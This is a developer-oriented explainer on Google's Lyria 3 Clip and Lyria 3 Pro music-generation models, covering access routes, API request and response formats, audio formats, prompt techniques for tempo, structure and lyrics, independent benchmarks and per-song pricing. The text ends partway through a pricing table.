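# Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro for developers: Google's March 2026 release through the Gemini API

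## The March 2026 release and the three ways to reach the models

Lyria is Google's family of AI models for generating music. On 25 March 2026, Google opened two new Lyria models to developers. Lyria 3 Clip generates 30-second clips, and Lyria 3 Pro generates whole songs of up to about three minutes. Both models take a written description, with or without images, and return finished stereo audio, which can include singing in a range of languages. They launched worldwide in public preview, meaning any developer could use them but Google had not yet declared them stable.

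Google's main announcement, *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*, pointed developers to the Gemini API, the company's general interface for using its AI models from other software, and to Google AI Studio, a website for trying them. A companion post, *Lyria 3 Pro*, added Vertex AI, Google Cloud's AI platform for businesses.

The companion post also covered products for people who don't write code. Google added Lyria 3 Pro to Google Vids, a video-making app, and to ProducerAI, a tool for songwriters and producers. Google told its office customers in *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) that subscribers to the Gemini app, its AI assistant, could make three-minute tracks from the same day. Unlike these products, the developer release let other companies build the models into their own products. Lyria 3.5 came out on 3 September 2026 and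 is now the full-song model in Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*.

### APIs, keys, model IDs and previews

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and receive results. Someone using the Gemini app types a request and hears the song in the app. A developer using the Gemini API writes a program that sends the request to Google's servers and receives the audio. The program can then play it in a game, add it to a video or save it.

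Google uses an API key, a secret string of characters that the program sends with each request, to determine whom to bill. Each key is linked to a "project", a record in Google's cloud system that holds the billing details and permissions. A new user who accepts the terms in AI Studio gets a project and a key automatically. Anyone who obtains the key can run up charges on the project, so Google tells developers to treat it like a password. It also tells them to keep the key on their own server, because users can extract it from a phone app or a web page. Since the launch, Google has started issuing a more secure type of key and set September 2026 as the month from which it would refuse the older type, so a program written in March may have needed a new key by the autumn.

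The request must also specify a model by its ID, since the same API serves models for text, images, speech and video. The ID is `lyria-3-clip-preview` for Lyria 3 Clip and `lyria-3-pro-preview` for Lyria 3 Pro. A developer can switch from clips to full songs by changing only this ID.

Both IDs end in "preview". Google recommends its stable models, which usually do not change, for most finished apps. Developers may also use preview models in finished apps, and usually have to pay for them, but Google can shut a preview down quickly. According to the Gemini API release notes, which also record the Lyria 3 launch (Google, 2026), Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small text model, on 3 March 2026, released the stable version on 7 May and shut the preview down on 25 May. Developers who had built on the preview ID had less than three weeks to switch to the stable version.

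For Vertex AI customers, the preview terms in Google Cloud's *Lyria 3* (2026) allow commercial use and sharing the generated music with others, within the limits of their agreement with Google.

### Earlier Lyria models

Google launched the first Lyria model in 2023, but outside developers couldn't build with one until 2025. On 9 April 2025, Google Cloud added Lyria to Vertex AI for approved customers only. In *Vertex AI is now the only platform with generative media models*, Barkley (2025) told anyone interested to contact their account representative. Six weeks later, on 20 May, Google opened Lyria 2 to business customers on the same platform, as Collins (2025) announced in *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*.

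Lyria 2 (`lyria-002`) was much more limited than its successors. According to Google Cloud's *Lyria API*, it accepts a description in US English and returns 30 seconds of instrumental music. It does not accept images. One request field lets developers list things to leave out, such as drums, and another sets a "seed", a number that makes the model try to reproduce an earlier result. The date of its full release is a little unclear. Google Cloud's specifications page, *Lyria 2*, gives 27 October 2025, five months after Collins's announcement.

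Also on 20 May 2025, Google released Lyria RealTime, an experimental model that streams instrumental music without a fixed end instead of producing a finished song. According to Google's *Real-time music generation using Lyria RealTime*, the developer's program keeps a connection to Google's servers open while the music streams back. The program steers the music with short weighted descriptions, such as "Piano" at 2.0 and "Meditation" at 0.5. The user can change the weights while the music plays, and can also adjust the tempo, the key or how busy the notes are.

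Google DeepMind's *Lyria RealTime API* gives a maximum delay of two seconds between a change and its effect. The model keeps the delay this short by generating music in short chunks. It bases each chunk on the audio just before it and a numerical summary of the current descriptions, so a new instruction takes effect in the next chunk. Google DeepMind wanted using the model to be more like playing an instrument than ordering a song, and suggested uses such as live performance, art installations and video games. Lyria RealTime stayed available alongside the new models after March 2026, and a developer who needs music that responds to a player from moment to moment would still choose it over either of them.

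Google first released Lyria 3 in a consumer product, the Gemini app, on 18 February 2026. Adults could use it to turn a description, a photo or a video into a 30-second track. Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026), in *A new way to express yourself*, named three advances over earlier Lyria models: the model wrote the lyrics itself, users had more control over style, vocals and tempo, and the tracks were more realistic and musically complex. They described the feature as a fun way for people to express themselves and said the goal was not to create a musical masterpiece.

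The Decoder's launch-day report, *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3*, described Suno, a competing music service, as the only widely available high-quality option.

Developers got access five weeks after users of the Gemini app. The March release added singing, lyrics, image input and prompts in languages other than English to what `lyria-002` offered, and Lyria 3 Pro could generate tracks roughly six times as long. It also gave developers outside Vertex AI a song-making model, where previously Google had offered them only the RealTime stream.

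### Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria 3 Pro

Both models accept the same kinds of input and can generate vocals. They differ in track length, generation speed and the uses Google intends for them.

| | Lyria 3 Clip | Lyria 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID | `lyria-3-clip-preview` | `lyria-3-pro-preview` |
| Length | Always 30 seconds | Up to about three minutes |
| Purpose | Quick drafts, loops, background music, social media posts | Full songs with intros, verses, choruses and bridges |
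| Intended user | Developers who need fast results or send many requests | Developers who need a finished song of studio quality |
| Name in AI Studio's menu | Lyria 3 (30s) | Lyria 3 Pro (Full Song) |

Google presents Lyria 3 Pro as the flagship, but it also expects developers to use it together with Lyria 3 Clip. The June 2026 version of its developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3*, recommends trying out a prompt on Lyria 3 Clip, which is faster, before generating the full-length version with Lyria 3 Pro. However, Lyria 3 Pro cannot extend a clip. It composes new music from the prompt, and even the same model may give a different result when it gets the same prompt twice. A draft on Lyria 3 Clip therefore shows whether the wording leads to the right genre, instruments and mood, but the melody will probably not carry over to the full-length version.

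Google uses the name "Lyria 3" in two senses, which causes some confusion. In the developer guide, it means the family, made up of Clip and Pro. In AI Studio's menu, "Lyria 3 (30s)" means the clip model alone. Google Cloud uses both senses. *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026) introduces Lyria 3 as a family and a few lines later gives the same name to the 30-second model. Google Cloud's overview page, *Lyria*, also uses "Lyria 3" for the model that makes 30-second clips, and lists Lyria 3 Pro as making 184-second tracks. The 30-second limit therefore applies only to Lyria 3 Clip. The model IDs are the safest guide because they are the same everywhere.

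### Google AI Studio, the Gemini API and Vertex AI

All three routes give access to the same two models, but they differ in how much a developer has to set up and what else Google provides with the models.

AI Studio lets developers try the models in the browser. They pick a model from a menu, describe the music and listen to the result. For the Lyria 3 launch, Google added a music page with a composer mode for building a song section by section. The page requires a paid API key. Google also published small demo apps in AI Studio, including an alarm clock that wakes the user with a new song about the day's weather and appointments.

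The Gemini API is for putting music into an app. Developers can sign up with an ordinary Google account, and Google supplies code libraries for Python, JavaScript, Go, Java, C# and other languages. The service is simpler than Vertex AI, but according to Google Cloud's comparison of the two, all customers pay the same price, and there is no business-level support, uptime guarantee or certification for handling regulated data.

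Vertex AI fills those gaps. Google aims it at organisations that need audio on demand and in large quantities, such as game studios and video platforms. Customers need a Google Cloud account with billing enabled, and their programs authenticate through a service account, a software identity whose permissions an administrator can control. The platform offers 24-hour support, contractual uptime commitments, volume discounts, a choice of where Google stores the data, and reserved computing capacity. It also supports compliance with rules such as HIPAA, the US law on health data. These features belong to the platform as a whole, so customers may want to check which of them apply to a model still in preview.

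Google's pages can confuse readers about when the models launched on Vertex AI and what the platform is called. Google Cloud's documentation lists 25 March 2026 as the release date of both models, but the companion post from the launch mentioned only Lyria 3 Pro on Vertex AI, and Google Cloud did not publish its own announcement of both models until 7 April, when Gupta and Miyara introduced them. According to DoiT, a cloud consulting firm, Google renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, so newer documentation for the same service uses the new name.

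Google and DoiT disagree about which route a serious product should take. Google advises most developers to use the Gemini API unless they need specific controls for large organisations. DoiT considers that API good for quick trials but expects any extended use to require something only Vertex AI offers. Its first example is security, where it wants service accounts in place of API keys. That objection is weaker now that Google ties each new API key to a service account. Google's advice seems right for a small app that puts a song in a birthday greeting, but a health company or a broadcaster with strict rules on where its data is stored has good reason to start on Vertex AI. Developers who choose wrong can switch fairly easily, since Google's current code library works with both services.

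## What a request sends and what comes back

A program gets a song from the Gemini API by sending one request with a model ID and a description of the music. The API returns the audio and some accompanying text, such as the lyrics, in one response.

Developers can write the request in two formats, the older `generateContent` and the newer Interactions API. According to Google's *Interactions API*, a page in its developer documentation, the newer format became generally available in June 2026 and is the one to choose for new projects. This short Python program uses it to generate a 30-second clip:

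```python
from google import genai
import base64

google_ai = genai.Client()  # finds the API key in the environment

result = google_ai.interactions.create(
    model="lyria-3-clip-preview",
    input="A sea shanty about a lost umbrella, with accordion.",
)

for step in result.steps:
    if step.type != "model_output":
        continue
    for block in step.content:
        if block.type == "text":
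            print(block.text)
        elif block.type == "audio":
            with open("shanty.mp3", "wb") as file:
                file.write(base64.b64decode(block.data))
```

### The request

`genai.Client()` prepares the connection to Google. It reads the API key from an environment variable, a setting on the developer's computer or server, so the key doesn't have to appear in the code.

A request needs only two fields, `model` for the model ID and `input` for the prompt. Developers can ask for a particular tempo, mood or set of lyrics in the prompt. Google's *Lyria 3 Clip Preview* gives an input limit of 131,072 tokens, which is nearly 100,000 English words at an average of about three-quarters of a word per token.

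A developer can also send up to ten images. `input` then becomes a list, with the text prompt and each image as separate items. Each image item contains the file type, such as JPEG, and the image encoded as text.

It is a little unclear how the images influence the music. Google tells developers that the model composes music inspired by what the images show. However, its model card for Lyria 3 lists text as the only input, and the *Interactions API* page uses Lyria as an example of a model that doesn't accept images. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the Gemini app converts images and videos to text before passing them to Lyria 3, which probably explains the discrepancy. If the API does the same, the music can reflect only what the text description captures. A developer who wants the song to mention the red bicycle in the corner of a photo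 should probably include it in the prompt too.

### How Google processes the prompt

Google discloses only an outline of what happens on its servers. Safety filters check every prompt and block some. A prompt rewriter interprets the developer's instructions. The model then plans the song's structure, such as its intro, verses and choruses, before it generates any audio. Google says this planning makes the song musically coherent.

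Google doesn't explain how the rewriter works. In image and video generators, a rewriter is typically a language model that expands a short request into a detailed description. The same approach would make sense here, because Google trained Lyria 3 on audio paired with captions at different levels of detail, and the model may follow prompts more closely when they resemble detailed captions. A request for "a sad song" might therefore become a much longer description, including a tempo and instruments the user never chose.

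Developers can't see the rewritten prompt or the model's planning. Some Gemini models return summaries of their reasoning and let developers set how much reasoning they do, but Google offers neither option for Lyria 3. This makes some mistakes hard to trace. If a developer asks for a cello and hears none, the rewriter may have dropped it or the audio model may have failed to produce it. The lyrics and structure description returned with the song are the closest thing to a record of the plan, but Google doesn't say how closely the audio follows them.

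### What the model card discloses

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's design, training and limitations. Google published the Lyria 3 model card with the consumer launch in February 2026 and updated it in March. The card describes the architecture in one sentence, as latent diffusion applied to "temporal audio latents".

In training, a diffusion model learns to remove random noise that engineers have added to real examples. To make something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a clean result remains.

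Doing this directly on sound would take a lot of computing power. Three minutes of stereo audio, at 44,100 measurements per second in each channel, comes to nearly 16 million numbers. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed version instead. One network turns recordings into a much shorter series of numbers, called latents. The diffusion model learns to generate these, and another network turns them back into sound. "Temporal" means that the latents follow the order of the music, each representing a slice of time.

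The card also names three stages of training:

- **Pretraining.** The model learns from captioned recordings how descriptions relate to sound. The card calls this stage "conditional" without defining the word. Engineers often use it to mean that they label the training examples, for instance by quality or safety, so that they can later steer the model towards the better kind.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model continues training on examples of the behaviour its developers want, usually a much smaller set.
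- **Reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback.** The model generates music, people or a "critic" score the results, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. A critic is usually another model that does the scoring automatically, although the card doesn't define this term either.

These explanations describe the general techniques because Google gives no details of how it applied them. Google mentions the three stages only in a list of measures to reduce risk. The Batch presents them as the model's three phases of training, which seems a fair reading, but it's unclear from the card whether the people and critics judged the songs on safety, musical quality or both.

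Google also doesn't disclose the model's size, how many hours of music it trained on or how many noise-removal steps it needs to make a song. Google says it trained the model on its own Tensor Processing Units, but not how many it used or for how long. It describes the training data only in general terms. The card doesn't mention the prompt rewriter. It also treats Lyria 3 as a single system, so it doesn't explain how Lyria 3 Pro can keep a song going for three minutes when Lyria 3 Clip always stops at 30 seconds.

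### Reading the response

The response arrives as JSON, a text format that organises data into named fields. In the Interactions API, the fields include an ID, a status such as "completed" or "failed", and a list of steps. Each step contains one or more blocks, and each block has a type. Text blocks hold either the lyrics or a JSON description of the song's structure, and an audio block holds the song.

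JSON can carry only text, so Google encodes the audio in base64, which writes any file using 64 ordinary characters. Every three bytes of audio become four characters. The program has to decode the text before it saves the file, as the example does with `base64.b64decode`.

Text and audio arrive in the same list, so a program should check the type of every block. Google Cloud's *Generate music with Lyria* includes a sample response with the lyrics in the first step, a description of the song's structure in the second and the audio in the third. If a program treated the first block as the song, it would try to save the lyrics as an MP3, and if it kept only the audio, it would discard lyrics that a karaoke or greeting-card app might want to show. The program also has to distinguish the lyrics from the description, or it might display the description as a verse.

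Google's library has two shortcuts that avoid the loop. `output_audio` returns the last audio block and `output_text` returns text. Google recommends them for convenience but warns that they may not capture everything in a response that mixes text and audio. Google's technical reference for the Interactions API defines `output_text` as the text from the last model output only, so it could miss the lyrics if the lyrics, description and audio arrive as separate outputs, as they do in Google Cloud's sample. The loop avoids this problem by going through every block.

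Developers will have to find out exactly what the text looks like. Gupta and Miyara advertised "timed lyrics", which would help an app highlight each line as the singer reaches it, but Google Cloud's sample response has only a placeholder for the lyrics. Lyria 3 Clip also doesn't support structured outputs, a feature of some Gemini models that lets developers specify which fields a JSON reply must contain. An app that depends on a particular field in the structure description could therefore break if a later response omits it.

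### `generateContent`, the Interactions API and Vertex AI

Both models accept requests in either of the Gemini API's two formats. Google Cloud's instructions for Lyria 3 on Vertex AI use a version of the Interactions format. All three formats contain the same information, but their fields have different names and positions.

| | `generateContent` | Interactions API | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
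| Credential | API key | API key | Access token |
| Model ID | In the address of the request | In the `model` field | In the `model` field |
| Prompt | A text part inside `contents` | The `input` field | A text block inside a `user_input` step |
| Text in the response | A part with `text` | A text block | A text block |
| Audio in the response | A part with `inline_data` | An audio block | An audio block |

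A developer moving from `generateContent` to the Interactions API has to change the field names and add a step to decode the audio. In Google's Python examples for `generateContent`, the library has already decoded the audio, so the program can write it straight to a file. The older `generateContent` format has become simpler since the launch. In early April 2026, Google's examples included a `response_modalities` field that asked for both audio and text. Google later dropped the field from its basic examples, and it now says that the lyrics and structure always come with the audio.

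Google calls `generateContent` "legacy" but still fully supports it, so developers with a working program have no urgent reason to switch to the Interactions API. They may want to switch eventually, because Google plans to launch all new models and features there.

The two formats also differ in what Google keeps. By default, the Interactions API stores each request and its result for 55 days for paying customers and one day for free users. Paying customers can shorten this to as little as seven days, and a program can delete a stored interaction by its ID. Storage lets a chatbot continue an earlier conversation without resending it, but music apps gain less from this because Lyria 3 can't revise a song it has already made. Developers whose apps handle family photos or private lyrics may therefore want to turn storage off by setting `store` to false. Google says an app that does this can't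 use background mode, in which a program starts a long job and collects the result later.

On Vertex AI, the request URL contains the customer's project ID, and a temporary access token replaces the API key. The prompt is nested one level deeper than in the example above. The program can include an image in the request or give the location of one already in Google's cloud storage, which avoids uploading the same image repeatedly.

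Businesses that already use Lyria 2 on Vertex AI face a bigger change. Lyria 2 uses a separate method, `predict`, which takes the prompt in the `instances` field and returns WAV audio in the `audioContent` field. To upgrade, developers have to change the model ID and rewrite both the request and the code that reads the response.

### MP3, WAV and file sizes

Both models return MP3 files by default. MP3 makes files smaller by discarding details that listeners are unlikely to notice, and saving an MP3 again after each edit loses a little more quality. A standard WAV file keeps every measurement of the sound, so it is a better starting point for editing.

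Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether Lyria 3 Pro can produce WAV. In early April 2026, the table in Google's developer guide listed both MP3 and WAV for the model. By June, the table listed only MP3, but the text further down still included instructions for requesting WAV by setting the `response_format` field. Most likely, the table now shows only the default format.

The code example in the June guide sets `response_format` to "audio" without mentioning WAV, so a developer who copied it would probably get an MP3. Google's technical reference also lists a `mime_type` setting, which accepts `audio/wav`. Adding this to the request seems the best way to ask for WAV, but Google writes the value inconsistently in its examples for the newer Lyria 3.5. The English guide uses `AUDIO_WAV` in a `generateContent` request, while the Japanese version, *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*, uses `audio/wav`.

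It is safer for a program to check the file type returned with the audio than to assume it matches the request. In Google Cloud's sample response, the type is `audio/mpeg`, another label for MP3.

WAV files are large enough to affect how a developer designs an app. Google gives the sample rate as 44.1 kHz, or 44,100 measurements per second, having corrected an earlier figure of 48 kHz. If each measurement takes 16 bits, or two bytes, as on a CD, a three-minute stereo song comes to:

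44,100 measurements × 2 channels × 2 bytes × 180 seconds = 31,752,000 bytes, or about 31.8 MB

Base64 encoding makes the audio a third larger, so the program has to download about 42.3 MB. If it keeps the encoded text in memory while decoding, it needs about 74 MB per song, so a server handling ten songs at once would need about 740 MB for the audio alone. The 184-second maximum that Google Cloud gives for Lyria 3 Pro adds only about 2% to these figures.

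MP3 files are much smaller. Google doesn't state the bit rate, which determines the size, but at a common setting of 192 kilobits per second, a three-minute song would be about 4.3 MB, or 5.8 MB in base64. A 30-second clip would be about 0.7 MB. MP3 is the obvious choice for apps that only play songs to users.

The Interactions API also has settings to choose the bit rate and to return a link to the audio instead of the audio itself. A link would avoid the large base64 download. Google doesn't say whether either setting works with Lyria 3.

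## Controlling tempo, structure, lyrics and mood

Developers control the music almost entirely through the wording of the prompt. The API has no settings for length, tempo or key, so a developer who wants a two-minute song at 96 beats per minute has to write that in the prompt. According to Pika, an AI video company that resells Lyria 3 Pro, the model also has no field for a seed or a negative prompt (a description of what to leave out), both of which Lyria 2 has.

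Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* is a little confusing about how to exclude sounds, because it covers the Lyria models together and describes a `negative_prompt` field that appears to belong to Lyria 2. With Lyria 3, a developer would write "no drums" in the prompt itself.

An app can still offer its users menus. Artlist, a stock music company that sells access to Lyria 3, lets customers pick a genre, mood, video theme and tempo from lists. It presumably turns their choices into a text prompt, and any developer could do the same with a template.

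Artlist's *5 prompt tips for Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro* also lists which instructions the models follow well and which they follow badly. Artlist has a commercial interest in the models and gives no figures or test method, but the list is useful because it is specific about failures, and parts of it contradict Google's advice.

### Genre, mood, instruments and images

*Ultimate prompting guide for Lyria 3 models* (Nguyen and Chinoy, 2026) recommends describing the genre first, then the mood, instruments, tempo, vocals and lyrics. Artlist starts with just a mood, a genre and a subject, as in "An epic rock ballad about dogs."

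Genre has the widest effect because it also determines how the model fills in what the prompt leaves out. If a developer names no instruments, the model picks ones that suit the genre. *6 tips for prompting Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) gives the example of "1950s jazz", which will probably produce saxophones and trumpets. A developer who wants something else can name an era or particular instruments, such as a slide guitar or a TR-808 drum machine.

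Google encourages people to blend genres, but Artlist finds that the music usually follows only one of them. Naming one genre and bringing in the other through its instruments might work better, for example "a funk song with classical violins".

Developers describe the mood with adjectives such as "nostalgic" or "aggressive". They can also ask for it to change, perhaps from a quiet piano opening to a loud chorus. Artlist reports that the models follow prompts for mood, energy and general instrumentation very well, but not prompts for very specific instrumentation or for audio effects such as tape hiss. Google's own sample prompts include vinyl crackle, a similar effect, but developers who need it may have to add it afterwards with audio software.

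A request can also include up to ten images to set the mood. The text prompt should explain what to take from them, such as the colours of a sunset or the plot of a storyboard. On Vertex AI, the models also accept PDF files, so a company could send a creative brief without converting it.

### Tempo, key and loops

Developers can specify the tempo in beats per minute (BPM), as in "120 BPM", in words, or in both, as in "slow tempo around 70 BPM". At launch, Google said developers could set a specific tempo "with high accuracy", but its only examples were "fast" and "slow". Artlist says the models follow specific BPM instructions very well.

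The key is the set of notes a piece is built on, and developers request it with a phrase such as "in G major" or "D minor". Minor keys often sound sadder than major ones. Google lists the key as a normal part of a prompt, but Artlist says the models don't interpret it well. An app that plays Lyria's music alongside other recordings should therefore check each track's key, because clashing keys sound wrong together.

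Tempo matters most for loops, one of the uses Google suggests for Lyria 3 Clip. Musicians group beats into bars, and in 4/4 time, the most common pattern in pop music, each bar has four beats. A loop sounds smooth if it ends exactly where a bar ends. The number of bars in a 30-second clip is:

BPM × 0.5 minutes ÷ 4 beats per bar = BPM ÷ 8

A bar in 4/4 lasts 240 ÷ BPM seconds, so a 30-second clip holds exactly 15 bars at 120 BPM but 10.625 bars at 85 BPM. When the 85 BPM clip loops, the music jumps back to the start two and a half beats into the eleventh bar. To fix the loop, the developer can keep the first ten bars, which last 28.24 seconds, and cut the remaining 1.76 seconds.

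| Tempo | Bars in 30 seconds | Length of one bar | Loops without trimming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 BPM | 10 | 3 seconds | Yes |
| 85 BPM | 10.625 | 2.82 seconds | No |
| 96 BPM | 12 | 2.5 seconds | Yes |
| 120 BPM | 15 | 2 seconds | Yes |
| 128 BPM | 16 | 1.875 seconds | Yes |

Any tempo that is a multiple of eight BPM gives a whole number of bars. Since pop music is often written in groups of four bars, 96 or 128 BPM may loop more naturally than 120, which leaves the last group one bar short.

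This arithmetic assumes that the model hits the tempo exactly and starts on the first beat. An error of 1 BPM shifts the end of the clip by half a beat, which is easy to hear. MP3 files also usually contain a tiny silence at the start and end. For reliable loops, an app should detect the beats in the finished audio and cut there, rather than rely on the requested tempo. Artlist's help page warns that 30-second tracks usually start and end abruptly. This is a drawback in a video but suits a loop, which shouldn't fade out.

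### Section tags, timestamps and length

Section tags are labels in square brackets, such as [Intro], [Verse], [Chorus], [Bridge] and [Outro]. They mark which part of the song each piece of text describes. Each verse usually has new words, a chorus repeats the main tune and words, and a bridge adds contrast before the song returns to familiar material.

Developers can schedule changes in a song with timestamps, giving either a range, such as [0:10 - 0:30], or a starting point, such as [00:15], followed by what should happen then. Nguyen and Chinoy use seven timestamps to plan a three-minute song that opens with a gospel choir, adds a hip-hop beat at 15 seconds and a rapper at 30, and ends on a long choir chord. They also suggest using timestamps to match music to scene changes in a video.

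Google Cloud also suggests giving each section its own key, tempo and intensity, with wording such as "Intensity: 1/10". One of its examples is a 60-second instrumental at 80 BPM that changes section every 12 seconds.

Those 12 seconds are exactly four bars, which may help because Artlist reports that the model often rounds precise timestamps to the nearest bar. At 80 BPM, rounding could move a change by up to 1.5 seconds, enough for a drum hit to miss a cut in a video. A developer can avoid this by placing every timestamp at the start of a bar.

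The prompt also sets the length of a Lyria 3 Pro song, either through a phrase such as "create a 2-minute song" or through the last timestamp. Google kept this method for Lyria 3.5. When Sonilo, a competing music company, asked Lyria 3.5 for exactly 60 seconds, the sound ended after about 59.6 seconds but the file lasted 61.884 seconds. This was only one test, but it suggests that apps with a fixed running time should trim the file themselves.

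### Lyrics, voices and languages

A developer can name a subject and let the model write the lyrics, or supply finished ones. For finished lyrics, Nguyen and Chinoy advise writing "Lyrics:" before the first line. They also mention putting the lyrics in quotation marks, while Google's developer guide puts them under section tags. The developer has to mark the lyrics somehow because they are in the same block of text as the instructions. Otherwise, the model might treat the lyric "slow down, my love" as a request to change the tempo, or sing the instruction "add drums here".

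Backing vocals go in parentheses. According to McHugh-Johnson, writing "Let's go (go)" in the Gemini app makes backing singers echo the last word. McHugh-Johnson also recommends keeping the lyrics short for a 30-second track. Developers can use timestamps to control when the singing starts and stops. Google blocks some requests, including ones for copyrighted lyrics or a particular artist's voice.

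Developers can also describe the singer's gender, range, tone and delivery in the prompt. Nguyen and Chinoy suggest words such as "gravelly" and "breathy". Artlist says the models handle gender and general style very well but have trouble with references to pitch and with detailed textures such as "gravelly". Its advice isn't entirely consistent, as one of its recommended prompts includes a "gritty voice".

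By default, the model sings in the language of the prompt. A developer can also write in English and name another language, and one of Google Cloud's examples is a prompt for a duet in English and French. If an app inserts a user's words into an English template without naming a language, a French customer might get an English song. Nguyen and Chinoy list eight supported languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. Artlist claims on its help page that all languages are supported, but it would be wise to test any that Google doesn't list.

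For music without singing, Google's examples end with "Instrumental only, no vocals."

### Building a full prompt

Suppose a developer starts with this:

```text
A song about the last bus home.
```

The model has to choose everything except the subject, so two requests could produce a country ballad and a techno track. Adding a genre, a mood and instruments narrows the range:

```text
A warm, wistful folk-pop song about the last bus home, with
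fingerpicked acoustic guitar, upright bass and brushed drums.
```

The developer then adds the tempo, key and singer:

```text
96 BPM, in G major. A female singer with a clear, soft voice,
singing in English.
```

This is a good point to try the prompt on Lyria 3 Clip before moving to Lyria 3 Pro for the full song.

The developer then schedules the sections. At 96 BPM, a bar lasts 2.5 seconds, so four bars take 10 seconds and eight take 20. The developer can give the intro and outro four bars each, and every verse and chorus eight, for a total of 40 bars, or one minute and 40 seconds. Each section then starts at the beginning of a bar.

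Finally, the developer adds the lyrics. Each verse and chorus has four lines, which gives the singer about five seconds per line. The full prompt looks like this:

```text
Create a 1-minute-40-second folk-pop song about the last bus home.
Mood: warm and wistful.
Tempo and key: 96 BPM, G major.
Instruments: fingerpicked acoustic guitar, upright bass, brushed drums.
Vocals: a female singer with a clear, soft voice, in English.
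Backing singers in the choruses only.
```

[0:00 - 0:10] Intro: Guitar alone. Intensity: 2/10
[0:10 - 0:30] Verse 1: The singer and the bass enter. Intensity: 3/10
[0:30 - 0:50] Chorus: The drums enter. Intensity: 7/10
[0:50 - 1:10] Verse 2: The drums become quieter. Intensity: 4/10
[1:10 - 1:30] Chorus: Full band, same words as before. Intensity: 8/10
[1:30 - 1:40] Outro: Guitar alone, ending on a long chord. Intensity: 2/10

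Lyrics:

[Verse 1]
The driver nods, I find a seat
Rain is drumming on the street
Half the town is fast asleep
And I have puddles round my feet

[Chorus]
Last bus home (last bus home)
Counting lamps along the road
Last bus home (last bus home)
Nearly there and nearly warm

[Verse 2]
Past the school and past the mill
Past the shop that's closing down
All the lights are green and still
On the quiet side of town
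```

The prompt doesn't mention 4/4 time because folk-pop normally uses it. If the result is wrong, the developer can change one line of the prompt and generate a new song, although other parts of the music will probably change.

### Text mode and composer mode

The music page in AI Studio offers two ways to write a prompt. In text mode, the developer describes the music in ordinary language, including details such as tempo or key. This suits short prompts like those in the early steps above.

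In composer mode, each section of the song, such as the intro or a verse, has its own timing, intensity and description. A developer can make the second chorus louder without searching through a long block of text. People who have never seen a timed prompt can still plan a song.

Google doesn't explain how composer mode passes these choices to the model. Composer mode may well turn them into a prompt like the one above, since the same three choices appear in Google Cloud's written format for timed songs. If so, it gives no control that the API lacks, and developers could build a similar editor into their own apps.

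### How accurately the models follow prompts

No published test appears to measure how often Lyria 3 follows a requested tempo, key, timestamp or set of lyrics. Google claims "high accuracy" for tempo but published no figures to support it.

The model card doesn't settle the question either. Google evaluated how well Lyria 3 represents genres, moods and instruments, and the card reports better prompt adherence "with lyrics". It doesn't specify which model Lyria 3 outperformed on this, and Lyria 2, one of the models Google compared, can't generate vocals.

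The closest independent evidence is *TTM-Bench* (Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 music generators. It extracted descriptions of 100 commercial recordings and used a language model to turn the descriptions into prompts. It then generated 2,000 thirty-second tracks with each system, removed any vocals and measured how closely the results matched the original recordings.

Lyria 3 had the highest score for "descriptor alignment", at 0.868 out of 1, ahead of Stable Audio 3 at 0.834 and Lyria 2 at 0.827. This is encouraging for tempo control, but only 40% of the score comes from BPM. Another 10% depends on whether the music falls into the right category from slow to fast, and the remaining half on whether it sounds warm, bright or harsh. If Lyria 3 did perfectly on everything else, its BPM score could be as low as 0.67. It came second on genre and third on the overall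 match between text and sound. Adorni and colleagues didn't test keys, timestamps or lyrics.

Research on competing models gives some reason to doubt that Lyria will reliably follow a requested key. In *Beyond Prompted Agreement*, Wang (2026) generated groups of three clips from the same description, one with no key specified and two with different keys. Software detected the exact key requested in about two-thirds of clips from ACE-Step 1.5 and Stable Audio 3, but in only 5.5% from LeVo2. Some of the misses may be detection errors, since the software agreed with human experts only about 80% of the time.

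Wang also found that adding "4/4 time signature" to Stable Audio 3 prompts that had no instruction about beats reduced the share of clips with four beats to the bar from 96.9% to 56.3%. Lyria 3 may behave differently, but the result is a reason to leave 4/4 out of a prompt unless the model keeps choosing another time signature.

Google's request limits make large tests of Lyria difficult. Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) had hoped to include it in *MADlibs*, but the limits made this impossible. They tested three other models with 10,000 prompts in each of five styles. The choice of model affected the music more than the prompt style did, partly because each model had its own tendencies, such as producing certain tempos more often.

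Developers can run a smaller version of Wang's test on their own prompts by generating clips with no key specified, with G major and with another key, then comparing how often G major appears in each case. Wang reduced random variation by using the same seed for all three clips in a group. Lyria 3 has no seed setting, so developers would need to generate several clips from each prompt to separate the effect of the key instruction from chance.

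## What each song costs

On the Gemini API, Google charges $0.04 for each Lyria 3 Clip output and $0.08 for each Lyria 3 Pro song. There is no free tier. The newer Lyria 3.5 also costs $0.08 per song, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation.

Google lists only a price per song for Lyria 3, so a prompt with full lyrics and ten images costs the same as "a sad song". It bills most of its text models by the token, so longer prompts and answers cost more. Google halves the price of many text models for developers who can wait for their results, but it lists no such discount for Lyria 3.

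Some apps also use a text model to write the music prompt, and developers pay for that separately. In one of Google's launch demos, Gemini 3 Flash analyses a video and describes a suitable soundtrack for Lyria. Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost $0.002, a twentieth of the price of a clip. Analysing a long video would cost more.

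### Vertex AI prices

Google warns that prices on Vertex AI may differ from those on the Gemini API, but for Lyria 3 the standard prices are the same. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* also lists discounts for customers on one-year and three-year savings plans:

| Price per output | Standard | One-year plan | Three-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
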